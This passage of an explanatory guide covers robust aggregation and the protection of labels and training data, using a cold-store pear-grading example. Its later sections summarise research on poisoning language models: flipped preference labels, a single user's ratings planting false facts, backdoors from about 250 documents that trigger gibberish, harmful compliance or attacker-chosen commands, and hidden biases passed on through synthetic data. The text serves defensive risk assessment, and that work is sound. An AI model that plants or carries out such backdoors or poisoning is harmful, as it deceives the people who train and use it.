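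| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Mixing wasn't best against every attack. Under the small-shift attack from 2019, the geometric median reached 92% alone and 81% with mixing. Based on these figures, an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect should still prefer mixing.

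The argument about the 25 sensors still applies to both methods. Mixing turns the five readings of 5 °C into 3.5 °C and leaves the others at 3 °C, so the median is still 3 °C. In *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning*, Yi, You and colleagues (2023) describe two kinds of attack that call for opposite responses and that a server can't tell apart. No single rule is guaranteed to beat the plain mean against both. Yi, You and colleagues suggest that the server prepare two candidate models, one for each kind of attack, and let the workers vote after testing both on fresh samples of their data. These tests provide information that the server couldn't get by using a better formula.

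### What honest minorities lose

If the five warm sensors are accurate, a robust rule reports 3 °C while the fruit beside the door is at 5 °C. The operator would do better to treat the door as a separate zone with its own alarm. However, a zone with five sensors tolerates only two corrupt ones, so a single bad factory batch could control the zone's reading. The five sensors there should come from different batches.

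Labelers can be in the same position. Suppose five of the 50 know that the rough brown skin of a russet pear is harmless, while the rest mark it down as damage. Grading by the median will keep rejecting sound pears, even with more labelers who have the same training, but cutting some of the pears open will reveal the error.

Some disagreements have no ground truth to settle them. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) discuss content moderation, where honest users disagree about which words are abusive. They argue that discarding outliers can amount to ignoring minorities' views, which they consider unethical. A dishonest user can exploit this concern by claiming to hold a minority view. In such cases, the operator has to decide whose judgement should count before choosing a rule for combining inputs, because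 otherwise the rule will favour the majority by default.

### Noise, identities and the server

The proofs usually assume that the noise in honest inputs averages to zero and has bounded variance. A loose wire that makes an honest sensor report −100 °C once a week breaks the second assumption in practice. The error that the proofs allow grows with the variance of the honest inputs, so it becomes very large in any round with such a reading. Rejecting physically impossible values before applying the rule restores a useful limit.

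Averaging over time works as calculated only if the noise is also independent from round to round. If the correlation between a sensor's errors in consecutive rounds is 0.8, averaging with β = 0.9 leaves 0.57σ of noise instead of 0.23σ. Five corrupt sensors can then move the median by about 0.09 °C, and the rule fails its test even without lasting offsets. The operator can calculate this correlation from recorded data and can reduce it by taking readings further apart in time.

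The theorems take f, or an upper limit on it, as given, so the operator should recount f whenever the company changes a supplier, an employment agency or a labeling tool.

Averaging over time also works only if the same sources stay corrupt. If a different batch of five sensors gives bad readings every five rounds, an average over ten rounds contains bad readings from at least ten sensors. For this kind of rule, f must therefore be the number of sources that could be corrupt at any time during the period being averaged. Operators must also confirm from serial numbers and account records that each history belongs to one device or person.

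Yi and colleagues state the usual assumptions about communication. The server is honest, and corrupt workers can't make other workers faulty, or falsify or block their messages. In the cold store, "the server" includes everything between a sensor and the rule, such as the radio gateway, the database, the people who can edit it and any AI agent that summarises messages before the system counts them. If five sensors share a gateway, whoever controls it controls all five reports. Signed readings protect against falsified messages, but the operator also has to look for missing ones.

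### Sources that are silent in some rounds

A limit on f covers all sources, but the rule is applied only to those that report. Suppose five of the 50 labelers are corrupt and the system picks five labelers at random for each photograph. The corrupt ones will form a majority for about one photograph in 209. This does little harm if each photograph counts equally and grades are limited to a range, but it matters much more if one photograph decides whether to accept a large delivery.

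A single bad training round can ruin the model, as Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) point out in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*. An earlier method avoided this problem by requiring at least three times as many workers in each round as there are corrupt workers in total, so five corrupt workers would require at least 15 workers per round.

Malinovsky and colleagues remove this requirement. In most rounds, each sampled worker sends only the change in its gradient since the previous model, and the method clips that change to a limit proportional to the size of the last model update. Occasionally, a larger sample of workers sends full gradients instead. Even a round in which every sampled worker is corrupt can then do only limited damage. Malinovsky and colleagues prove that training converges, given a known upper limit on the corrupt share.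 They also suggest similar clipping for other robust methods, but give no proof for those.

Missing readings can bias an average even when no one withholds them deliberately. If cold drains the batteries, sensors in the coldest corner drop out first and the average of the remaining readings is too high. The operator should count the missing sensors and also compare their usual readings with those of the others.

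### Is a labeler as dangerous as a Byzantine source?

Much of Byzantine theory assumes that a corrupt source can send any gradient. The cold store's labelers can't, because the company trains the model and they only choose grades. They can attack only through data poisoning, which means corrupting the training data while the training itself runs as intended. The theory might therefore seem too pessimistic for them.

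Farhadkhani and colleagues proved in 2022 that false data and false gradients can be equally harmful in personalised learning, where each user has a model and all users share a global one. If a user can steer the global model to a target with false gradients that settle to a fixed value, they can also get it as close to that target as they like with false data, and vice versa. This is because a user with enough data can make their own model settle almost anywhere, and correct calculations from that model then produce the gradients the user wanted.

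The proof works only if each user's error is convex (shaped like a single valley), the learning rate is constant, and users can supply enough data to determine their own models. Deep neural networks generally don't meet these conditions, although the theory can apply to the last layer if the others stay fixed. A labeler who grades a set number of photographs chosen by the company, on a scale from 0 to 10, has much less freedom than the theorem assumes.

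One consequence is that, with F poisoners among N users, no algorithm can guarantee an error in the global model below

F / (N − F) × the largest disagreement between honest users

For the 25 sensors, this gives an error of 5/20 × 2 °C, or 0.5 °C, the same as for a rule that sides with the majority. If two honest labelers' standards differ by a whole grade, five poisoners among 50 labelers can force an error of 0.11 grades.

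Two years later, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that, for a broad class of training problems, defending against Byzantine sources isn't excessive even if poisoning is the only threat. Poisoning alone already forces an error of order (f/n) × ζ²/μ, and a trimmed mean with momentum keeps the error to the same order even against Byzantine sources.

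They also compared corrupting a few sources completely with corrupting every source slightly. If five of 50 labelers falsify all their labels, the unavoidable error is of order 0.1 × ζ²/μ. If a tenth of every labeler's labels are false, it is of order 0.1 × σ²/μ, where σ measures how much the gradients from one labeler's own examples vary. The first case is worse when gradients vary more between labelers than among one labeler's own examples. Assigning photographs to labelers at random helps here too, because it reduces ζ.

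Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, did find a gap, but in a different quantity, *uniform stability*. This is the largest change in the model's error on any case when one honest training example is changed and the model is retrained. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do badly on new ones. For convex problems and a rule that averages the n − f gradients that vary least, they proved that f poisoners among n sources add instability of order f/(n − f). If the f sources are Byzantine instead, and make up at least a third of the total, the added instability can reach order √(f/(n − 2f)).

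With 24 of 50 labelers corrupt, these expressions are 0.92 for poisoning and 3.5 for Byzantine sources, leaving out constants and factors common to both. With five corrupt, the best upper limits are of order 0.11 and 0.33, but nobody has proved that the gap is real when fewer than a third are corrupt. In simulations with one to seven of 15 workers corrupt, Byzantine sources always did more harm than the worst possible poisoning.

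The gap arises because a Byzantine source can watch the training and react when a single honest example changes. A poisoner has to choose the data beforehand, and the gradients computed from it are subject to the same limits on length as honest ones. The results are compatible because the 2022 theorem assumed a better-informed poisoner, who could tailor false data to everyone else's actual data, and because, as Boudou and colleagues note, it covers only training without a robust rule. Byzantine theory can be too pessimistic about how well a model will handle new cases, though not about the error that heterogeneity makes unavoidable.

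An operator can choose between the two sets of figures by checking what the labelers can see. The poisoning figures apply if labelers finish grading before training starts and never see the model's output. If they see the model's suggestions every week, they can adapt to them, so the Byzantine figures are safer.

Outside partners who compute their own gradients are Byzantine by default. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a partner show cryptographically that an update follows from a dataset fixed in advance, without revealing the data. The proofs limit a Byzantine source to poisoning its data, but they don't prevent that poisoning.

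### Checklist

| Assumption | How to check it | What the operator loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Honest sources are similar | Compare long-run averages, or grades for the same photographs | Errors that keep shrinking with more data |
| Differences don't grow with the average gradient | Plot the spread of gradients in a trusted trial run | Tolerance of nearly half the sources, which falls to 1/(2 + B²) |
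| Honest noise is limited | Look for extreme readings from sound devices | A useful limit on the error |
| Noise is independent between rounds | Correlate each source's successive errors | Most of the benefit of averaging over time |
| f is not too low | Recount shared suppliers, agencies and tools | Any limit on the error |
| The same sources stay corrupt | Match histories to devices and people | The guarantees of rules that use past reports |
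| The server and its connections are honest | Review who can alter, drop or summarise reports | Every guarantee |
| All sources report in each round | Count the reports and see who is missing | The honest majority in some rounds |
| Poisoners can't react during training | Find out whether labelers see the model's output | The lower instability proved for poisoning |

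## Securing human labels and ratings

Every label produces a gradient for training the cold store's model, even though labelers can't send it gradients directly. Suppose the 50 labelers also compare pairs of short quality reports written by an AI model, and the company trains that model to write more like the reports they prefer. How much one labeler's bias affects the model depends on how each comparison changes it and how the company combines comparisons from different labelers.

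### From a comparison to a change in the model

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, describe the usual way to build a reward model. Developers remove the last layer of a language model, so that it turns each answer into a list of several thousand numbers, called features. A new last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the answer's score. If the answer that a labeler chose scores m points more than the one they rejected, the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice a probability of

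p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and training adjusts the weights to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly, without a reward model. Here m is a constant c times how much training has raised the log odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, calculate how reversing the label on one comparison changes a DPO update. Let v be the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's features, p the probability the model currently gives the honest label, and c a constant. The honest label changes the parameters by c(1 − p)v, and the reversed label changes them by −cpv. The difference is cv, whatever the model currently predicts. This is exact only if the model is *log-linear*, meaning that training adjusts a single layer of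 weights on fixed features.

A labeler who reverses a comparison between two nearly identical reports has almost no effect on the model, but reversing many comparisons between a long report and a short one pushes the model in much the same direction each time, so the effects add up.

Annotators can also introduce bias before they compare answers, through the prompts they write. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that in Anthropic's public preference data, the same annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the two answers to it. That annotator therefore chose both the question the model learns from and the preferred answer. They suggest giving the two jobs to different people, which would prevent the person ranking the answers from also choosing the prompt.

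### Labelers who want to steer the result

Some labelers have opinions about how the model should behave and will exaggerate to get their way. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) gives the example of a user who rates an answer 0 or 10 to pull the average towards their more moderate real opinion. Labelers can manipulate comparisons in a similar way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that ordinary preference training combines people's choices like a Borda count, an election in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. A voter can hurt a strong rival to their favorite by ranking it below candidates they like even less.

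A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show with small examples that existing methods lack this property. Suppose one labeler cares only about detail and another only about clarity. Report A scores 0.5 on each, while report B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on clarity. If both labelers are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike clarity as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises that labeler's real satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75.

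One labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, even with unlimited data, by misreporting what they care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with a case like the following. Suppose 49 labelers care mildly about detail and the 50th cares only about clarity. Report A is full of detail. Report B has no detail, a trace of clarity and a lot of formal wording, which nobody cares about. If the 50th labeler claims to care about formal wording as strongly as the method allows, B wins, even though it has almost nothing the group values.

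The proof covers only one method, which adds up the labelers' estimated preferences. In the example, each of the 49 honest labelers has a preference only 1/49 as strong as the method allows, so the 50th labeler outweighs them all by exaggerating. That labeler acts only by choosing between answers, as any labeler can, but must also know what the others want.

### Why strategyproof training costs so much

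Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that with k labelers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction among labelers. With 50 labelers, the guarantee is at most 2%.

The proof uses a classic result about elections. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that can produce at least three different winners and never rewards a false vote must be a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as a possible answer. Each labeler values their first choice at 1, their second at slightly less than 1 and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, which leaves two possibilities:

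- One labeler dictates. The other 49 may all share a favourite that is the dictator's second choice, and put the dictator's favourite last. The winner is then worth about 1 in total, although another answer is worth almost 50.
- Only two answers can ever win. All 50 labelers may then prefer a third answer and value both possible winners at almost nothing.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. If every labeler has a different favourite but they all share a second choice, a random dictator never picks that second choice, even though it would satisfy nearly everyone.

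These are worst-case results, and they measure success by labelers' satisfaction. That suits questions of taste, but not questions of fact, such as whether a pear is bruised. Strategyproofness also offers less protection against bribery than its name suggests. It removes the gain from exaggerating, but a bribed labeler who really wants one grower's fruit to pass can vote for it without misreporting any preference.

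### A median of separate estimates

Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to avoid the 1/k limit. Their method estimates each labeler's feature weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

The main condition is that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best model then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative. A labeler who wants more detail when the median labeler wants less is already above the median, so exaggerating that preference doesn't change the median. Errors in the estimated weights can occasionally reverse a sign, so the method is only approximately strategyproof. With d features and n comparisons per labeler, the possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion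 to √(d/n), provided the comparisons cover the range of models that training could produce.

The condition fails if features come as a package, as when more detail always makes a report longer. The method also needs a lot of data. Leaving out constants, its loss of welfare is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

The second term shrinks to the size of the first only when n reaches k³, or 125,000 comparisons from each of the 50 labelers. The first term is 20 times as large for a reward model with 4,096 features as for one with ten. The method could suit a simple grading model with a few features, but its guarantee is very weak for a full language model.

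In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set aside the estimation problem and assume that labelers report their preferences. They prove that a vote on each question the model will face is strategyproof, meaning that nobody gains by voting against their own preference. The theorem about votes with three or more possible winners doesn't apply, because each question has only two possible answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a weaker guarantee, a limit on how much a group can gain by misreporting.

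People may not respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that in laboratory experiments, people sometimes misreported even when honesty was their best strategy.

### Weighting labelers by their record

Hao and Duan avoid the median and give more weight to labelers who turn out to be right. In each round, labelers state the probability that customers will prefer one answer to another. Once the company learns what customers actually preferred, it updates each labeler's weight:

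new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets the severity of the penalty. Someone who believes the probability is 70% expects a squared error of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they say 100%. A labeler who wants as much weight as possible therefore does best by being honest. Hao and Duan prove that the gap between this method's average error and that of the best single labeler shrinks towards zero over time, which isn't true of the plain average. Their simulations agree, but they used randomly generated preferences.

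Hao and Duan also find that the median encourages dishonesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude the opposite because the two papers assume different motives. Hao and Duan's labelers each want the system to use their report, so under a median they all report the same number, whatever they believe. Kleine Buening and colleagues' labelers care about how the finished model behaves. A contractor hoping for more work may resemble the labelers who want their reports used, and a bribed one is closer to those who care about the model's behavior.

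This scheme barely penalizes small biases because the penalty grows with the square of the error. A labeler who adds five percentage points to every honest estimate increases their expected squared error by only 0.0025. With 50 labelers, weekly rounds and the α that Hao and Duan recommend for a year, that labeler loses less than 4% of their relative weight by the end of the year. The method also needs the true outcome of each comparison. A labeler can also build up a high weight on ordinary cases and then use it to bias the labels for one grower's fruit.

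### What one user's ratings can do

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attack by a single chatbot user who could only ask questions and rate the model's answers. They trained small open models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated examples, 200 from the attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset. Most tests used KTO, a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

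To find an upper bound, the researchers first let the attacker put the false answers directly into the training data, which users can't do. The table lists this test separately from the others and shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

| Attacker and aim | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged upper bound, invented facts | 97% | 93% |
| Ordinary user, invented facts | 51% or 65%, depending on the version (5% before) | Old answers returned |
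| Ordinary user, false financial news | 81% (34% before) | Old answers returned |
| Ordinary user, insecure program code | 53% | 60% |
| Ordinary user, invented facts, trained with DPO | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice results are striking, but people mostly ask chatbots open questions. On those, the invented facts and false news didn't take hold with up to 5,000 examples, even when the attacker supplied 40% of them. With 10,000 examples, half of them from the attacker, the model gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model could already write both secure and insecure code and only needed a push towards one. Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to the rest, but the DPO figure of 11% is far below 51%.

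The effect depended mainly on the number of hostile ratings and much less on their share. In the financial-news test, the model still gave the false answer to 73% of multiple-choice questions when 100 hostile ratings were placed among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the hostile ratings all push in one direction, while ordinary ratings push in unrelated directions and don't cancel them. They cite a similar finding for poisoned training documents. Nobody has shown that 100 ratings would matter among the millions that a large service collects, or after any filtering it may apply.

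The models' scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. The cold store would be open to the same kind of attack if it let suppliers rate its chatbot's answers and trained the chatbot on the unfiltered ratings.

### Studies of reversed labels

Kusaka and colleagues studied an annotator who can reverse preferences but can't change the answers. They reversed 5% of the labels in two public datasets, chosen by an earlier method to make a model write longer answers. They then trained three language models with DPO. Answers became 25% to 44% longer with one dataset and 55% to 163% longer with the other.

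They then looked for attacks that needed fewer reversals. A reward model with a few thousand features can't distinguish every pattern of labels in a dataset of 160,000 comparisons, so many different sets of reversals lead to the same model, and some of these sets are smaller than others. Their method needed 8% to 30% fewer reversals and still lengthened the answers, though often by less. It didn't reduce the number of reversals on a dataset with fewer training examples than features.

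A real labeler can reverse labels, but this attacker can also see the whole labelled dataset and choose the most useful labels to reverse anywhere in it. Five of the cold store's 50 labelers provide 10% of the labels, so they would have to reverse half of their own to reverse 5% of the total. If honest labelers agree with one another 80% of the time, these five would agree with them only about 50% of the time. That is much more than a slight bias, and simple checks would catch it.

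Yang, Xu and Lai assume a similarly well-informed attacker who wants the finished model to match a precise target. In small tests on real preference data, their search methods could find the right labels to reverse, seven out of 50 in one case and ten out of 401 in another. They had constructed each target so that reversing some set of labels would reach it, so the tests don't show how often a real attacker's target would be reachable.

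A defender can use the mathematics of label-reversal attacks to prove that some attacks are impossible. If each reversed label moves the gradient by at most one unit, ten reversals pushing in the same direction could move it by ten units. If no two directions have a cosine similarity above 0.2, ten reversals can move it by at most √(10 + 0.2 × 10 × 9), or about 5.3 units. An attacker whose target requires more than that can't reach it with ten reversals. The operator can calculate this limit without knowing who is dishonest, but only for a specific target and a log-linear model, and the attacker might still get part of the way.

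Earlier studies mostly gave the attacker more power. Rando and Tramèr found that mislabelling 0.5% of the data was enough to plant a backdoor in a reward model, but that the backdoor needed about 5% to survive in the finished language model. Their attacker also wrote the prompts. PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests by Fu and colleagues, measured how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preference data. Hillel and colleagues place it among studies that typically let the attacker control both the question and the answer, which an ordinary labeler can't do.

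### Overlapping assignments

The simplest defence is to give the same item to several people. Suppose the 50 labelers have 10,000 photographs to mark as sound or bruised, and one labeler always answers "sound". Each person marks 200 photographs if each photograph goes to one labeler, and 600 if it goes to three and the majority decides.

If every pear is clearly bruised and honest labelers notice the bruise nine times out of ten, the dishonest labeler causes about 180 extra wrong acceptances without overlap and 97 with it. If every pear is such a close call that honest labelers split evenly, overlap raises the extra acceptances from 100 to 150. Overlap therefore protects well in clear cases but can increase one labeler's influence over close ones, because that labeler votes on three times as many pears.

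It is more valuable as evidence about each labeler. Suppose the labelers give numerical grades with random errors of about one grade. After 600 photographs, the operator knows the average difference between one labeler and the others to within about 0.05 of a grade. A bias of half a grade is ten times that margin and easy to detect, but a bias of a tenth of a grade is only twice the margin, and chance alone would produce a difference that large in about two of 50 honest labelers.

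The company should assign the overlapping photographs at random and not reveal which ones they are. Otherwise a group could arrange to grade the same items, or behave well only on the shared ones.

### Models of labeler error

A majority vote counts everyone equally. Dawid and Skene proposed a better method in 1979, which estimates the correct answers and each labeler's errors together:

1. Take the majority answer to each item as a first guess at the truth.
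2. For each labeler, estimate how often they give each answer when the truth is "sound" and when it is "bruised".
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how likely each item is to be sound.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

This method works well against a constant bias. Suppose a lenient labeler calls 95% of sound pears sound, but also 30% of bruised ones. When this labeler says "sound", the odds that the pear is sound rise by a factor of 0.95/0.30, or about 3. When they say "bruised", the odds that it is bruised rise by a factor of 0.70/0.05, or 14. The method gives less weight to the labeler's usual answer than to the rare one, so even a biased labeler provides useful information.

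The basic version assumes that labelers make their mistakes independently. If 17 of the 50 copy their answers from the same AI tool, they will agree even when the tool is wrong. The method then treats their agreement as a sign of skill and gives them more weight, which can make the result worse than a simple majority vote.

It also assumes that a labeler's error rates are the same for all items of a given kind. Suppose a labeler normally accepts 10% of bruised pears but accepts every one from a favoured grower, who supplies 2% of the bruised pears. The labeler's overall rate rises only to 11.8%. Estimating a separate error rate for each grower would expose this, but would require many more shared photographs.

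### Paying for honest answers

Peer prediction is meant to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to work by Prelec in 2004 and by Miller and colleagues in 2005. In the simplest form, the company pays a labeler whenever their answer matches another randomly chosen labeler's. If most people see the truth most of the time, an honest answer is the best guess at what the other labeler will say.

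Rewarding labelers for matching a random colleague discourages carelessness, but it also penalizes experts for correct labels. The five labelers who know that russet skin is harmless would match a random colleague only 8% of the time if they called such pears sound, and 92% of the time if they called them damaged.

Prelec's version, the Bayesian truth serum, also asks labelers to predict how everyone else will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 10% of labelers say "sound" but the typical prediction was 5%, each "sound" earns ln(10/5), or about 0.69 points, and each "damaged" loses about 0.05. The minority scores higher because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do.

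All such payments assume that labelers want the company's money more than anything they could gain by lying. A grower with a lorry full of bruised fruit can bribe a labeler with more than the few cents the company pays per photograph. Simple payments for agreement also let a group collect the full reward by always giving the same answer, and labelers who share an AI tool would do this without planning to.

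### Caps on influence

A company can limit how much any one person contributes, whatever their motives. The attacker in the chatbot study supplied 200 ratings. If each account could contribute at most 20 ratings on one topic, the same attack would need ten accounts. The limit's effectiveness depends on how well identity checks stop one person from opening several accounts.

For paid labelers, each person's share of the data matters more. If one unusually fast person provides a fifth of all comparisons, the operator can randomly discard some of that person's comparisons or give them less weight in training.

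The operator should apply the limit to the labels that people provided. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained a small AI annotator on some of the human labels (30% in most tests), let it label the remaining data, and got better results than with human labels throughout. This saves money, but if a company cuts its labelers from 50 to 15, each person's share of the human labels rises from 2% to almost 7%, and the AI annotator may repeat that person's biases across the whole dataset.

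Another option is to limit the influence of individual comparisons. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) rank comparisons by how much reversing each label would affect training. They then remove the top K, where K is the maximum number of labels an attacker could have reversed. The ranking doesn't depend on which answer won, so an attacker can't lower a comparison's rank by reversing its label. A gentler version keeps every comparison but gives the most influential ones less weight.

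Removing comparisons helps most when a few are much more powerful than the rest and the attacker has chosen those. If all the comparisons are about equally powerful, removing K of them leaves the operator with less data and barely weakens the attack. The guarantees also require a log-linear model and a K that isn't too low.

### Separate estimates and shared bias

The cold store can use a simple version of the per-labeler approach for its numerical grades. It assumes that

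grade = true quality + labeler's offset + noise

and estimates each offset from the shared photographs. Subtracting the offset corrects a lenient labeler's grades on all other photographs too. This needs only one number per labeler, so a few hundred shared photographs are enough. It fails if the labeler leans only on some items, for the same reason as the method of Dawid and Skene.

Comparing labelers with one another cannot reveal a bias that all 50 share, however much their work overlaps. In the equation, adding half a grade to every labeler's offset and subtracting half a grade from every photograph's true quality leaves the predicted grades unchanged. Peer payments would reward the shared bias, and caps would not reduce it because no single person is responsible for it. If most but not all labelers share the bias, the methods do even more harm because they identify the accurate minority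 as the problem.

Bias can enter the labels before anyone grades a photograph. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) warns that seeing an AI agent's behaviour before they start can shift labelers' preferences, so unrepresentative demonstrations amount to manipulation. Whoever chooses the examples in the cold store's training manual may have more influence than any labeler, and the operator should assess that person's role with this in mind.

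Ground-truth items can expose a shared bias. An AI judge is a weak substitute because it can miss problems that users notice. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had AI models revise faulty answers with and without a user's feedback. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%.

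They then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a strong AI judge which revision was better. On real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, and some of the remaining cases were ties. Human checks agreed only weakly with the study's automatic verdicts on whether a real problem had been fixed, so the tests with planted errors are more reliable. In those tests, the judge chose correctly in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

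An operator who discards human ratings whenever an AI judge disagrees could therefore lose the corrections the model most needs. If the judge knows no more about russet pears than most of the labelers, it will side with the 45 who reject them, and its agreement will look to the operator like independent evidence against the five who are right.

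## Judging the risk from poisoned training data

Models can learn from documents as well as labels. Suppose the cold store uses 20,000 documents to fine-tune the AI model that writes its quality reports. They include old inspection reports, growers' paperwork and text written by another AI model, and one contractor supplied 500 of them. An assessor first needs to know whether the contractor's influence depends on the share of poisoned documents, at most 2.5% here, or on their number. If it depends on the share, the company can weaken it by adding 80,000 clean documents, which cuts the share to at most 0.5%. If it depends on the number, the extra documents don't help, and collecting them gives more outsiders a chance to add poisoned ones.

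For one important kind of poisoning, experiments have found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the training data. One might expect the share to matter, because training averages gradients much as a mean averages sensor readings.

### Backdoors from a fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data at random positions. Models normally train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Some of the smaller models trained on half or twice the usual amount, and the researchers repeated each combination three times.

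The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 after the phrase meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

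The same pattern held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. In fine-tuning tests, a backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo comply with harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse. Whether the attack worked still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean fine-tuning data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so the model learns nothing from them about what to do after it, and adding more of them barely weakens the poison's effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples to learn the attack. That would explain why putting many poisoned examples in the same step made each one less effective.

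All of these attacks were backdoors, and the main experiment produced only gibberish. None gave a model a consistent bias in its ordinary answers, which is the greater worry for the cold store. The figure of 250 isn't a general safety limit, since *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of narrow attacks on fine-tuned models, used only ten poisoned examples. Its results depended heavily on the content. Models trained on poisoned examples with seven different years inserted 39 different years on average, but with people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three in the training examples.

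Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on general text, would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with models that operate a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens so that a trigger would make the model run a command the attacker chose. The backdoor survived three further stages of training on clean data. When the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in such work, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded on 13% of test prompts for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. A rare, artificial trigger worked on only about 10% of prompts, even in the largest model.

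These results don't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. Larger models did learn more from the same poisoned data. An operator who buys a model instead of training one therefore takes on a risk that later clean training may not remove.

### Leans that depend on the share

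*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied poisoned training data that gives a model a preference it shows without a trigger. The researchers told one AI model, the teacher, to favour a subject, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to ordinary requests. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject and trained other models, the students, on the rest. When asked about their favourites, the students often named that subject, while students trained on clean answers almost never did. The preference even passed between models from different companies.

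Here the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 had as strong an effect as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This comparison used one subject, Catholicism, and one family of student models.

The poisoned shares were also very large by the standards of pretraining. The main datasets were entirely poisoned, and the comparison used 40%. An attacker who controls one contractor's 500 documents can poison only 2.5% of the cold store's 20,000. An AI company that sells ready-made training text could easily reach the shares tested if the cold store bought nearly all its examples from it.

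Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found something similar with social stereotypes. Their teacher models wrote stories and code, and filters removed anything that mentioned the group in question. The researchers measured bias with questions that gave too little information to answer, so "unknown" was the only correct reply. The bias score rose when the student chose the stereotyped answer instead. The table gives the average rise, in points, for four stereotypes.

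| Student model | Trained on stories | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.5 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 16.4 | 5.5 |

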